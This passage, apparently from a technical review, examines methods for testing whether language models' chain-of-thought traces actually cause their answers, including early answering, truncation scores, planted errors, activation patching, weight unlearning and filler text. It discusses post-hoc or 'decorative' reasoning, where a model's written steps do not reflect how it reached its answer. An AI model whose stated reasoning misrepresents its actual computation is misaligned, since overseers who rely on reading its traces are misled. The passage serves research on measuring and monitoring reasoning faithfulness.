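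The answer's unfaithfulness score was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across the models and datasets. Part of this correlation may be built into the measure, because a model that is almost certain of its answer whichever earlier steps it sees shows hardly any dependence on them. Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right.

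The inefficiency score responded more strongly to its test. On MATH, it fell from 35.6% to 17.7% when the prompt told the Qwen3 model to avoid redundant reasoning, and rose to 48.5% when the prompt told it to expand on unproductive steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei also deleted the unproductive steps and had the models answer again from the remaining reasoning. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

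## Cutting the trace short

A simpler kind of deletion removes everything after a chosen point in the trace and makes the model answer from what is left. It does not require working out how the steps depend on each other. Lanham and colleagues proposed the version that later studies build on and called it early answering.

### Early answering

The procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model write a full trace, and record its final answer.
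2. Split the trace into n sentences.
3. For each i from 0 to n, give the model the question and only the first i sentences, and ask for an answer at once.
4. Record whether this early answer matches the final answer.
5. Repeat for many traces, and plot the percentage of matches against the fraction of the trace the model received.

With i = 0, the early answer is the direct answer. The test compares the early answer with the model's own final answer, whether or not that final answer is correct, so it measures how much the model depends on the trace rather than how much the trace helps.

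If the trace never changes the answer, the curve is flat at 100%. The later the answer settles, the longer the curve stays low. Lanham and colleagues summarise this as the area over the curve:

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(t) dt

Here m(t) is the share of early answers that match the final answer when the model has received a fraction t of the trace. The overall score is an average of the areas for each trace length, with more weight given to more common lengths. Suppose a set of four-sentence traces gives matches of 40%, 40%, 50%, 80% and 100% after zero to four sentences. If the points are joined with straight lines, the area is 0.6 under the curve and 0.4 over it.

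Very different patterns can produce the same average area. An average of 0.2 could mean that the first fifth of every trace settled the answer and the rest was redundant. It could also mean that four traces out of five had no effect on the answer, while the remaining one affected it up to its last sentence.

### Dependence and benefit

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran the test on a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a helpful assistant, using eight multiple-choice tasks and 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

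| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | +15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | +1.02 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | +3.77 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | +4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | +2.71 |
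| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | +2.28 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | +0.77 |

On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. When the trace was cut short, the model's answer rarely matched the one it gave after the full trace unless the cut fell in the last two sentences. We would expect this if the model were working out the algebra in writing.

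The score for ARC Easy was almost bound to be low. The model got about 96% of the questions right both with and without a trace, so the two answers had to agree on at least about 92% of them. The low score reflects how easy the questions were for this model, and isn't evidence that the model would ignore its trace on a question it couldn't answer directly.

LogiQA has the second-highest area, although the trace raised accuracy by only about one point. The trace must have changed many answers, but it introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected, or replaced one wrong option with another. The model depended on its trace as much on HellaSwag as it did on MMLU, but on HellaSwag the trace lowered its accuracy. A high area therefore doesn't mean that the reasoning was good, and a model can depend on its trace even when the trace barely improves accuracy.

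Newer models write far more, and much of the extra text comes after the early answer has stopped changing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced models in the Qwen3 family to answer after every sentence. The 4-billion-parameter model's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. Both figures are averages across multiple-choice questions, maths, search queries and choices between software tools. The answer almost never changed on the tool choices, so a different mix of tasks would give different averages.

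The early answers were also unstable. On the multiple-choice and maths questions, the model switched to another answer about three times per trace, then switched back within a few sentences. Datta and colleagues treat these switches as noise and smooth them out by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences.

### Truncation scores in log-probability

Counting matches misses any change in confidence that leaves the same answer in the lead. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, instead measure how much log-probability the model's answer loses when they cut the trace just before step i:

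sᵢ = log p(a|x,z) − log p(a|x,z₁…zᵢ₋₁)

The score for a trace is the average of sᵢ over its steps. Each sᵢ is the sum of the gains from step i to the end, so the average counts late gains more often than early ones. If gⱼ is the gain at step j, the average works out as

(1/n) Σ j gⱼ

A four-step trace scores 4 if it adds 4 units of log-probability in its last step, but only 1 if it adds them in its first. Like the area over the curve, this score mixes how much the trace contributes with how late the contribution comes.

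With natural logarithms, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 3.47 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.15 on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. Two other small models showed the same contrast. Part of the difference comes from the form of the answers. A model that is guessing on a true-or-false question still gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5, so cutting the trace can lower a confident model's log-probability by only about 0.69. The probability of a correct numerical answer can fall much further. Still, 0.15 is low even for true-or-false questions, which suggests that these models' answers on StrategyQA depended little on the written reasoning.

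### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used truncation to look for the sentence at which an answer becomes settled. They tested three open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, on four datasets: MATH-500 (competition maths problems), AIME 2025 (a harder maths competition), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions).

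After each sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and took the model's most probable answer. If pᵢ is the model's confidence after i sentences, the improvement at sentence i is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. The definition of pᵢ isn't quite consistent. The main text describes it as confidence in whichever answer the model currently favours, but an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. A jump to a confident wrong guess would count under the first definition but normally not under the second.

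Every trace has a largest jump, even if confidence climbs steadily, so the boundary is meaningful only if that jump is much larger than the others. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump was 4.6 times the second largest in the median trace, and most confidence values lay close to either the starting or final level. Scalena and colleagues report this ratio only for that model and dataset.

The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, models often had a confident guess that later changed. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when there was such a guess and 306 when the model went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

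Scalena and colleagues kept a trace only if the model's direct answer was wrong and the full trace raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This filter makes sense for locating a jump, but it removes idle traces, so the results can't be used to estimate how often traces are idle. Datta's group describe no such filter, and their figure of 32% is a better estimate of how often a trace changes an answer, although it comes from one small model.

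A second filter affected Gemma in particular. The method reads only an answer's first token, so it can't distinguish 49 from 420 if both begin with the token "4". Scalena's group therefore discarded traces where a different guess shared its first token with the final answer. The filter removed 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME 2025 and about 9% of traces overall.

They then corrupted numbers on each side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. They picked a percentage of the numbers at random and shifted each by between one and five. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there.

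| Numbers corrupted | Same answer, corruption before the boundary | Same answer, corruption after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the ending, the model could still rely on an intact beginning. But they removed the ending before corrupting the beginning, so the model couldn't use any correct numbers the ending might have repeated. A fairer test would corrupt the beginning and leave the ending in place. Corrupting half the numbers in the ending also changed 28% of the answers, which is more than the "little to no impact" the paper describes.

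### When an answer counts as settled

Studies place the settling point differently. *Drop the Act* (2026) takes the first step after which a forced answer is correct, Datta's group take the last change of answer, and Scalena's group take the largest jump in confidence. An invented six-sentence trace, whose final and correct answer is (D), shows how far these can diverge:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
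|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | (B) | (D) | (B) | (B) | (D) | (D) | (D) |
| Probability of (D) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In this six-sentence trace, the first correct answer comes after sentence 1, the last change at sentence 4 and the largest jump at sentence 5, so the redundant part is five, two or one sentences long, depending on the rule. The first-correct rule is the most likely to overstate redundancy, because a single lucky guess is enough to trigger it and brief switches are common. *Drop the Act* uses this rule but describes the result only as a measure of timing, which leaves open whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation.

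### Forced answers and free continuations

Forcing an answer puts the model in an unusual situation, since it might otherwise have kept thinking. *VERS* (2026) directly tests how much this matters. It let a model think until it had given the same forced answer four times in a row, then compared several ways of continuing from exactly that text. Returning the settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue. Ending the thinking and letting the model write an answer in its own way gave 49.4%, a loss of only 3.9 points. Forcing the answer therefore accounted for about ten of the 13.7 points, perhaps because a written answer leaves room for some working.

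In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the first 10% of its own traces on MATH-500, then either forced an answer or sampled eight free continuations. Only 34% of the forced answers were correct, but at least six of the eight continuations were correct on 70–75% of the problems. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, while the forced answer was 50. The gap persisted with five forcing phrases, and shrank to less than five percentage points when the model was given 70% of the trace.

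A free continuation gives the model the other 90% of the trace in which to work the answer out, so its success doesn't show, as Wang and Zhu conclude, that the model knows the answer before it can state it. If the model wrote the opening itself, a free continuation is just the rest of an ordinary trace, so accuracy averaged over many openings must equal the model's ordinary accuracy, however little the openings contain, provided the sampling settings and length limit are the same. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of these problems anyway, so its success from 10% of a trace mostly shows that it is good at them. In another of Wang and Zhu's examples, the forced answer was an intermediate value from a nested calculation, as we would expect if the model hadn't finished calculating.

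*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves the stronger result that an accurate forecast of the final outcome does not predictably rise or fall as the trace grows. Stopping is better than continuing only if an answer given now is more likely to be correct than the model's eventual answer. Both probabilities must come from the same point in the trace.

The two methods extend the two baselines used for measuring contribution in bits. With no trace, forcing an answer gives the direct answer, and letting the model continue freely samples from p(A|X). Forcing therefore tests whether the text so far is enough for the model to answer, while continuing freely tests whether the outcome is already predictable.

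In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) sample sixteen free continuations at every sixteenth token of a trace and record the share that ends in each answer. They call the resulting sequence of distributions the answer-distribution trajectory. The answer counts as committed from the earliest point after which one option keeps at least 80% of the continuations to the end. A trace is a "rescue" if the correct answer starts behind and finishes in the lead, and an "escape" if the correct answer starts in the lead and loses it. Entropy alone may not reveal these changes, because it can be the same whether 90% of continuations end in one answer or in another.

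They applied this to sixteen open models, most of them older than the current generation, on three sets of maths problems and one of school science questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the time of commitment had a standard deviation of 0.32 between traces from the same model and dataset, compared with 0.16 between models. A typical position for a model, such as Gemma's 13–23% on Scalena's measure, may therefore be a poor guide to an individual trace. The counts of switches need more caution, because when two answers are equally likely, a different one will often lead among the sixteen samples at the next checkpoint even if the reasoning in between had no effect.

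Early commitment on this measure isn't evidence that the trace contributes nothing. For the model that needs its trace for long multiplication, every continuation from the start reaches the right answer, so its commitment time is zero. But if the model were forced to answer at that point, it would get the answer wrong.

Forced answers seem to be more misleading on some tasks than on others. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's forced answers, given before any reasoning, matched its most common free answers on 67% of questions. Free reasoning improved accuracy by at most 1.9 points. The model may have had little to calculate. Zhou and colleagues also checked cases where a small reasoning model answered from a shortened maths trace without being forced. In 85.7% of these cases, the forced and unforced answers were either both right or both wrong.

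A correct forced answer doesn't show that the model had reached that answer before it was asked. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which uses forced answers alongside classifiers applied to the model's activations, notes that the model can combine information from all the earlier text in the few forward passes before it answers. The model may therefore finish the calculation only because the experimenter asked for an answer.

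### What the later steps do

When a step checks a correct answer and confirms it, the answer doesn't change. Cutting the trace before that step would therefore make the step look as redundant as padding. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to give the later steps an error to correct.

Zhou and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At 90 points where the model already had a correct answer to a maths problem, they inserted a sentence falsely stating that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The later reasoning could therefore correct an error, although it would have looked redundant without one.

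The same model rarely lost a correct answer when left to continue its reasoning. From 379 places in its traces where it had the correct answer, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of them all four fresh continuations kept the answer. Long traces also turned wrong answers into right ones. Zhou's group followed traces from a 7-billion-parameter model that were still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and found that accuracy on the same traces rose by 20.0 percentage points. Accuracy among the traces still unfinished at each length fell by 4.4 percentage points over that range, because traces for the easier problems had already finished.

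Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, argue that many late steps are empty. They tracked the probability of the correct answer through the models' activations and labelled some steps as continuation after commitment. In 314 traces, the answer never changed during a labelled step. This is weak evidence, because the label applied only to steps where the probability barely moved. A check that led to a correction would have received a different label.

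Their truncation test adds a comparison within each trace. They cut at the labelled step where the correct answer was most probable, forced an answer, and did the same at other steps. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a random cut, but this was partly to be expected, since a random cut may come before the model has found the answer. Compared with a cut one or two steps away, the advantage was 2.8 points. It was about 8 points on two sets of logic and tracking puzzles, and roughly zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. On PrOntoQA, a test of formal deduction, accuracy was 4.5 points lower after the labelled cut, though this could be chance. None of these comparisons includes the complete trace, so they don't measure what the ending added.

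Li and colleagues also kept the trace whole but replaced the labelled step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. This is better evidence that the models didn't use the labelled steps. But replacing a random step lowered accuracy so little that a difference would be hard to detect, and on PrOntoQA replacing the labelled step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

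A trace can end in padding without its beginning being post-hoc. Scalena's filter kept only traces where the model's direct answer was wrong, so the model needed at least some of the text before the boundary to get the answer right. If a 3,000-token Gemma trace reaches its boundary at 13%, that text is in the first 390 tokens, which are probably longer than a whole four-sentence trace from 2023. The other 2,610 tokens may include post-hoc reasoning in the wider sense that Liu and colleagues use, but the term doesn't fit the whole trace, because the model would have answered wrongly without the first 390.

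## Putting errors into the trace

Inserting an error into a trace tests whether the model uses what the text states, while cutting text tests whether the model needs it. A model that relies on a written number should carry a wrong number forward. But the model may detect the error and work around it, so the result depends on how much the model can write after the edit.

### One edit, three tests

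Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, give this working for the sum 111 + 435:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546.

Suppose an experimenter changes the second 511 to 611 and deletes everything after "611 + 30 =". The responses below are invented, but a single model could give all three.

| Test | What the model writes | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
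| Read only the next step | 641 | The model used the altered number |
| Let the model continue | 641. Wait, 111 + 400 is 511, so this should be 541. The sum is 546. | The edit had no effect |
| Add "= 641" and force an answer | 646 | The model used the altered number |

If the researcher compares only final answers, the model appears to have ignored the altered number, even though it used that number to write 641. Forcing the model to answer can also hide the effect. If the researcher had left the rest of the original trace in place, the model could have copied 546 from the last line.

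### Added mistakes

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had a separate language model rewrite one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, then had the tested model write the rest and choose an answer. In the Huhulian problem, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. Using the changed figure, the model got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose (C), 4.67%. Lanham's group say that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, but (D), 7.2%, is slightly nearer to 6%. If the model had picked (D), the test would have recorded no effect, because (D) was also the original answer.

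They scored this test with the area over the curve, as they did for truncation. The scores ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA and were higher than the truncation scores on all eight tasks. A false statement can mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no trace at all, so the higher scores don't show that the model needed its trace more than the truncation scores indicated.

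An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, especially for reasoning models, which often go back over their work. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to address this by scoring corrections separately. They inserted a false restatement of the answer options into the trace, and a language model judged whether the later reasoning openly corrected it or followed it. They counted a correction as faithful if the model kept its original conclusion, and counted following the error as faithful if the conclusion changed as the false statement implied.

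Six open reasoning models had average scores of 46–58% on GPQA Diamond and 49–68% on a set of factual questions. The wording of the error made a large difference. When the inserted step matched the answer options to the wrong letters, QwQ-32B scored 40% on GPQA if the step was worded as ordinary reasoning and 69% if it was worded as a second thought.

### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score every step of a long trace by altering the step and forcing an answer straight after it. They shift each number in the step by up to three, much as Scalena's group did around the commitment boundary, or delete the step if it has no numbers. They then cut the trace at that point and add the words "The final result is".

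Let s be the step and s′ its altered version. C is the text before it, C′ is the same text with its numbers altered, and a is the forced answer after the complete trace. The True-Thinking Score is

TTS(s) = ½ ( |p(a|x,C,s) − p(a|x,C,s′)| + |p(a|x,C′,s) − p(a|x,C′,s′)| )

The difference with C measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier text is intact, and the difference with C′ measures whether the step can support the answer when that text is wrong. For example, altering a step that checks a sum might lower the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier text is intact, but from 0.50 to 0.10 when it is corrupted. The score would be ½(0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. Using only the intact text would give 0.02, which would make the check look almost useless.

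Zhao and colleagues call steps with little effect "decorative" and report the share that score 0.005 or less. On MATH, that share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and influential steps were mixed within the same trace.

These shares may include many steps that the model needed. Early in a hard problem, a forced answer is unlikely to be right whether or not the latest step is correct. If the answer's probability is below 0.005 in all four conditions, the score can't exceed 0.005, however much later steps depend on the step being scored. Zhao's group found that later steps had higher scores on average, which fits this explanation.

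They tested the score by deleting steps. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. But the remaining steps may contain results that the model worked out in the deleted ones, so the test shows that the model can answer from the shortened text, not that it could have written that text without the deleted steps.

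A training experiment gives better evidence that some steps were dispensable. After Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces, its reasoning on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about two thirds of 732, so the reduction was about a third. That is much less than the cut to the training examples, which had half of their steps removed.

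Steps with low scores can still contain information the model could use. Zhao's group collected cases in which a model ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer based on corrupted numbers earlier in the trace. They calculated a vector from the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's activations at the check. Adding it at the best layer corrected about 51% of the answers.

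### Load-bearing steps

Two studies from September 2026 call a step load-bearing if later text or the answer depends on it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step, deleted the rest of the trace and let the model continue. They used GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

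The planted error led to a wrong answer more often on harder tasks, defined as those on which the model was less accurate before any edits.

| Model | Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy before edits | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Wrong answer after the edit | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy before edits | 55.3% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
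| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answer after the edit | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy before edits | 38.5% | 52.4% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Wrong answer after the edit | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Errors affected the DeepSeek model less on MMLU than on GSM8K. Jia and Mu treat this as a partial exception, but the model was also more accurate on MMLU, so the result is what their definition of difficulty predicts. But accuracy doesn't explain the differences between models. The DeepSeek model was much less accurate than Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard, yet planted errors changed far fewer of its answers. Jia and Mu suggest that training on reasoning had taught the DeepSeek model to check its work.

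The pattern also held for Gemma within MMLU, where every question has four options and the kinds of edits were the same. The error led to a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

A regression attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to whether the edit changed a number or made a false verbal claim, but this understates how much the kind of edit can matter. On multistep arithmetic, altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for false verbal claims. The size of the numerical change made little difference, since adding one to a number was about as harmful as doubling it.

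A wrong answer after an edit doesn't always mean that the model followed the error. On a hard question, any disturbance could change a correct answer. Some answers were also scored incorrectly. In a random sample, two human annotators found wrong answers in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found wrong answers in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases, so the order of the three tasks stays the same, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is smaller than in the table.

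Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a stricter test, in which the expected new answer is known in advance. Their prompts contained facts about invented names. The model had to follow a chain of two to six of these facts, writing the name it reached at each step. For each step, they prepared a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name and the chain to a different answer.

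They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They recorded the activations where the model wrote the new name and inserted them where it had written the original name. The visible text before that point stayed the same, but one layer now held the representation of the new name. They counted the final answer as depending on a step only if patching changed the answer to the predicted one.

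In Qwen3-4B, patching activations into the step's position at layer 8 produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of steps. Patching the same activations into a random position produced it 11.3% of the time, so the position of the step mattered. Changing the name in the text and letting the model continue produced it 88.2% of the time. The gap between changing the text and patching at the step was 20.2 points for two-step chains and 6.6 points for six-step chains.

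Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model depends on its steps. The gap between text edits and patches could also come from patches that fail. Even when they patched the relevant fact in the prompt, which the model had to use, the answer changed to the predicted one only 83% of the time. They treat this rate as the most a patch could achieve, and the text edit exceeded it. A patch at one layer also leaves the original name's representation in the layers below, where the model may still be able to use it.

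Difficulty had the opposite effect on their smaller model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of load-bearing steps fell from 68.4% in two-step chains to 29.7% in six-step chains, while the 4-billion-parameter model stayed between 75% and 79%. The two studies measure different things, because Jia and Mu count any wrong answer. But it isn't safe to assume as a general rule that models rely more on their written steps when a task is harder.

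### When the edit changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues examined what happens inside OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B when it processes an error in a trace. They used 256 additions of two three-digit numbers. The traces were based on how the model usually solves these sums and differed only in the numbers. The model may be able to do sums this easy without a trace, so it may not use the written steps.

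They first altered one number and checked only the next step, repeating this at five places in the trace. The model used the altered number in 39.3% of cases on average. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it used the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

They then let the model continue, and two people labelled 60 of the continuations. A language model labelled all 3,072.

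| What the model did after the error | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed it to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that brought the sum back on course | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Followed it in the working, then gave the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Comparing final answers would have shown an effect in only 3.3% of the hand-labelled cases, although most of the other continuations openly responded to the error.

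Kang's group regard the last two rows of the table as justifications of an answer the model already had. This is convincing when the working arrives at 601 and the model then gives 901, the correct sum. It is less convincing for the extra steps. In one example, the altered trace for 252 + 175 began "252 + 500", and the model added "- 325". It could have produced this step from 500 − 325 = 175 alone, without already having the final sum, 427.

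Given these corrections, Kang and colleagues tested whether the altered number changed how the model processed the trace. They used the step "511 + 30 =", where the model followed an altered 511 only 21.1% of the time. They left the text unchanged and patched the activations for the altered number into one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when they patched layers 5 to 19, and mostly wrote the original sum when they patched earlier or later layers.

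Their explanation is that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then draws on other parts of the text. A patch in the middle layers arrives too late for detection but early enough to affect the sum. By the later layers, the model has already extracted the information it uses from that position.

A further experiment tested this by controlling attention, the mechanism that determines how much information a transformer takes from each earlier token. Kang's group recorded attention patterns from 20 other additions with no errors and forced the model to use them while it processed an altered trace, so it could no longer shift its attention away from the altered number. As a control, they repeated the experiment with attention patterns from traces that contained errors.

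| Attention while processing the altered trace | Model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from traces with errors | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from traces without errors | 73.3% |

The 73.3% here matches the share of open corrections only by coincidence. The control matters because fixing the attention could have disrupted the model regardless of which traces the attention came from. Attention from traces with errors didn't make the model follow the number more often. Most likely, the model normally relies on the written number at this step, but relies on it less when it is inconsistent with the surrounding text. The edit therefore changes the mechanism the experimenter wanted to measure.

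Fixing attention is also an intervention, so the 73.3% figure doesn't directly measure how the model behaves on an ordinary trace. The effect was clearest at this step. At the step that copies the finished sum, both kinds of fixed attention made the model follow the altered number less often than it did with free attention. Three-digit addition is also much easier than most problems people give reasoning models.

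### What an unchanged answer can mean

After an error is inserted into the trace, a model may still reach its original answer because it never used the trace. It may also have detected the error and recalculated the step from the question or earlier working, or found the correct number elsewhere in the text. In the latter cases, the model may depend heavily on the trace as a whole while rejecting the faulty part. An unchanged answer alone is therefore not good evidence of post-hoc reasoning.

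*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models that answered correctly after a corrupted trace had solved the problem again from the question. When the question was removed but the corrupted trace remained, some models, especially larger ones, still answered correctly. Those models must have recovered the answer from correct information in the trace.

Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks a model "ignores its own reasoning". Their method can't establish this, because it alters only one step and leaves the question and the earlier working in place. They say that making the model continue prevents it from deriving the answer again from the question, but in one of their examples the model writes, "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7."

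Labelling what a model did with an error is also hard. The judge model labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that reached the right answer as silently bypassing the error, depending on its instructions. The human annotators agreed closely with each other and found fewer corrections than appeared in the study's main labels. Researchers who separate corrections from bypasses therefore need to check the labels against human judgments.

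### Controls

The simplest control is to alter every copy of the number. Kang and colleagues found that the model's continuation of "511 + 30 =" followed the change 9.4% of the time when they altered only the first 511, 21.1% when they altered only the second, and 100% when they altered both. Changing both to 611 still left a mistake in the trace, since 111 + 400 isn't 611, but the two copies agreed. Altering only the last mention of the finished sum never affected the answer shown to the user, while altering the last two mentions changed it 99.2% of the time. A low score from a single edit can therefore reflect a contradiction between copies rather than a lack of dependence on the number.

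Experiments that corrupt part of a trace need to control for where the answer appears. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions from GSM8K that ended with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution reduced Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When the answer line was removed, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The larger drop had therefore mostly measured the model copying the stated answer.

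Garcia also separated the working from the answer line. The same model was right 95% of the time when the working was wrong and the answer line was correct, but only 40% of the time when the working was correct and the answer line was wrong. Because the solutions were supplied, the experiment measures how a model reads finished working and provides little evidence about how it writes its own. Garcia recommends checking where the answer appears, testing every part of the trace, and measuring accuracy from the question alone.

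When an error in the trace leaves a model's answer unchanged, its accuracy from the question alone can provide evidence that it used the trace. Qwen 2.5-32B was right 94% of the time when given correct working and a wrong answer line, but only 30% of the time when given just the question. In most of these cases, it must have used the working to reject the wrong answer line. Without the 30% baseline, the model could have seemed to be ignoring the trace.

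When an edit changes the answer, the model may have followed the error, or the edit may have disrupted the model's reasoning more generally. Predicting the new answer in advance helps to distinguish these cases, as do random-position patches like those of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane. An equivalent of these patches in a text experiment would be to reword the step without changing its meaning, although a careless paraphrase can introduce a new error.

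### Editing the model instead of the text

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, edit the model's weights instead of putting false text in the trace. They argue that changing a fact in the trace leaves the original fact stored in the weights, where the model can still retrieve it.

Tutek and colleagues take one sentence of a trace at a time and train a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less probable. The training changes only one matrix in each layer, a type that earlier research had linked to stored facts. They then ask the edited model for a direct answer. If unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the trace as faithful.

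They applied this to four models of 3–8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions, using only cases where the direct answer matched the answer after the trace. Unlearning changed the answer for 22–71% of traces, depending on the model and question set, and adding a mistake to the text changed it for 16–65%. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

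The edits did little general damage. On average, the edited models gave the same answer as before to at least 94.8% of other questions from the same set, and accuracy on MMLU changed by no more than 0.3 points.

Unlearning can show whether the knowledge stated in the trace also supports the direct answer, so it is one of the few tests that could identify post-hoc but faithful reasoning. It doesn't measure the trace's contribution, because in every case Tutek's group included, the model gave the same answer with no trace, so the trace made no difference to which option it chose.

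A changed answer may have another explanation. If a sentence names the answer, training the model to make that sentence less probable may suppress the answer directly. In one of the paper's examples, unlearning the sentence that stated the prediction lowered the prediction's probability. Text that restates the answer poses a similar problem. As a control, an experimenter could unlearn a sentence that mentions the same answer in an unrelated context.

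An unchanged answer is also inconclusive, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have reached the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, but this holds only if the changes they did find came from losing the reasoning. They used factual questions partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic, so the method is hard to apply to the addition problems that Kang's group studied.

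## Replacing the trace with text that says nothing

A trace gives a model relevant text and extra token positions at which to compute before answering. Comparing answers given with a trace to direct answers measures the combined effect of both. To separate the two effects, researchers replace the trace with filler tokens, which are text of about the same length that carries no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. They can also substitute a trace written for another problem, and one diagnostic score is based on this substitution.

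### Dividing the gain

Let f be filler as long as the trace z. The direct-answer score is the sum of two gains:

log p(a|x,z) − log p(a|x, no trace) = [log p(a|x,f) − log p(a|x, no trace)] + [log p(a|x,z) − log p(a|x,f)]

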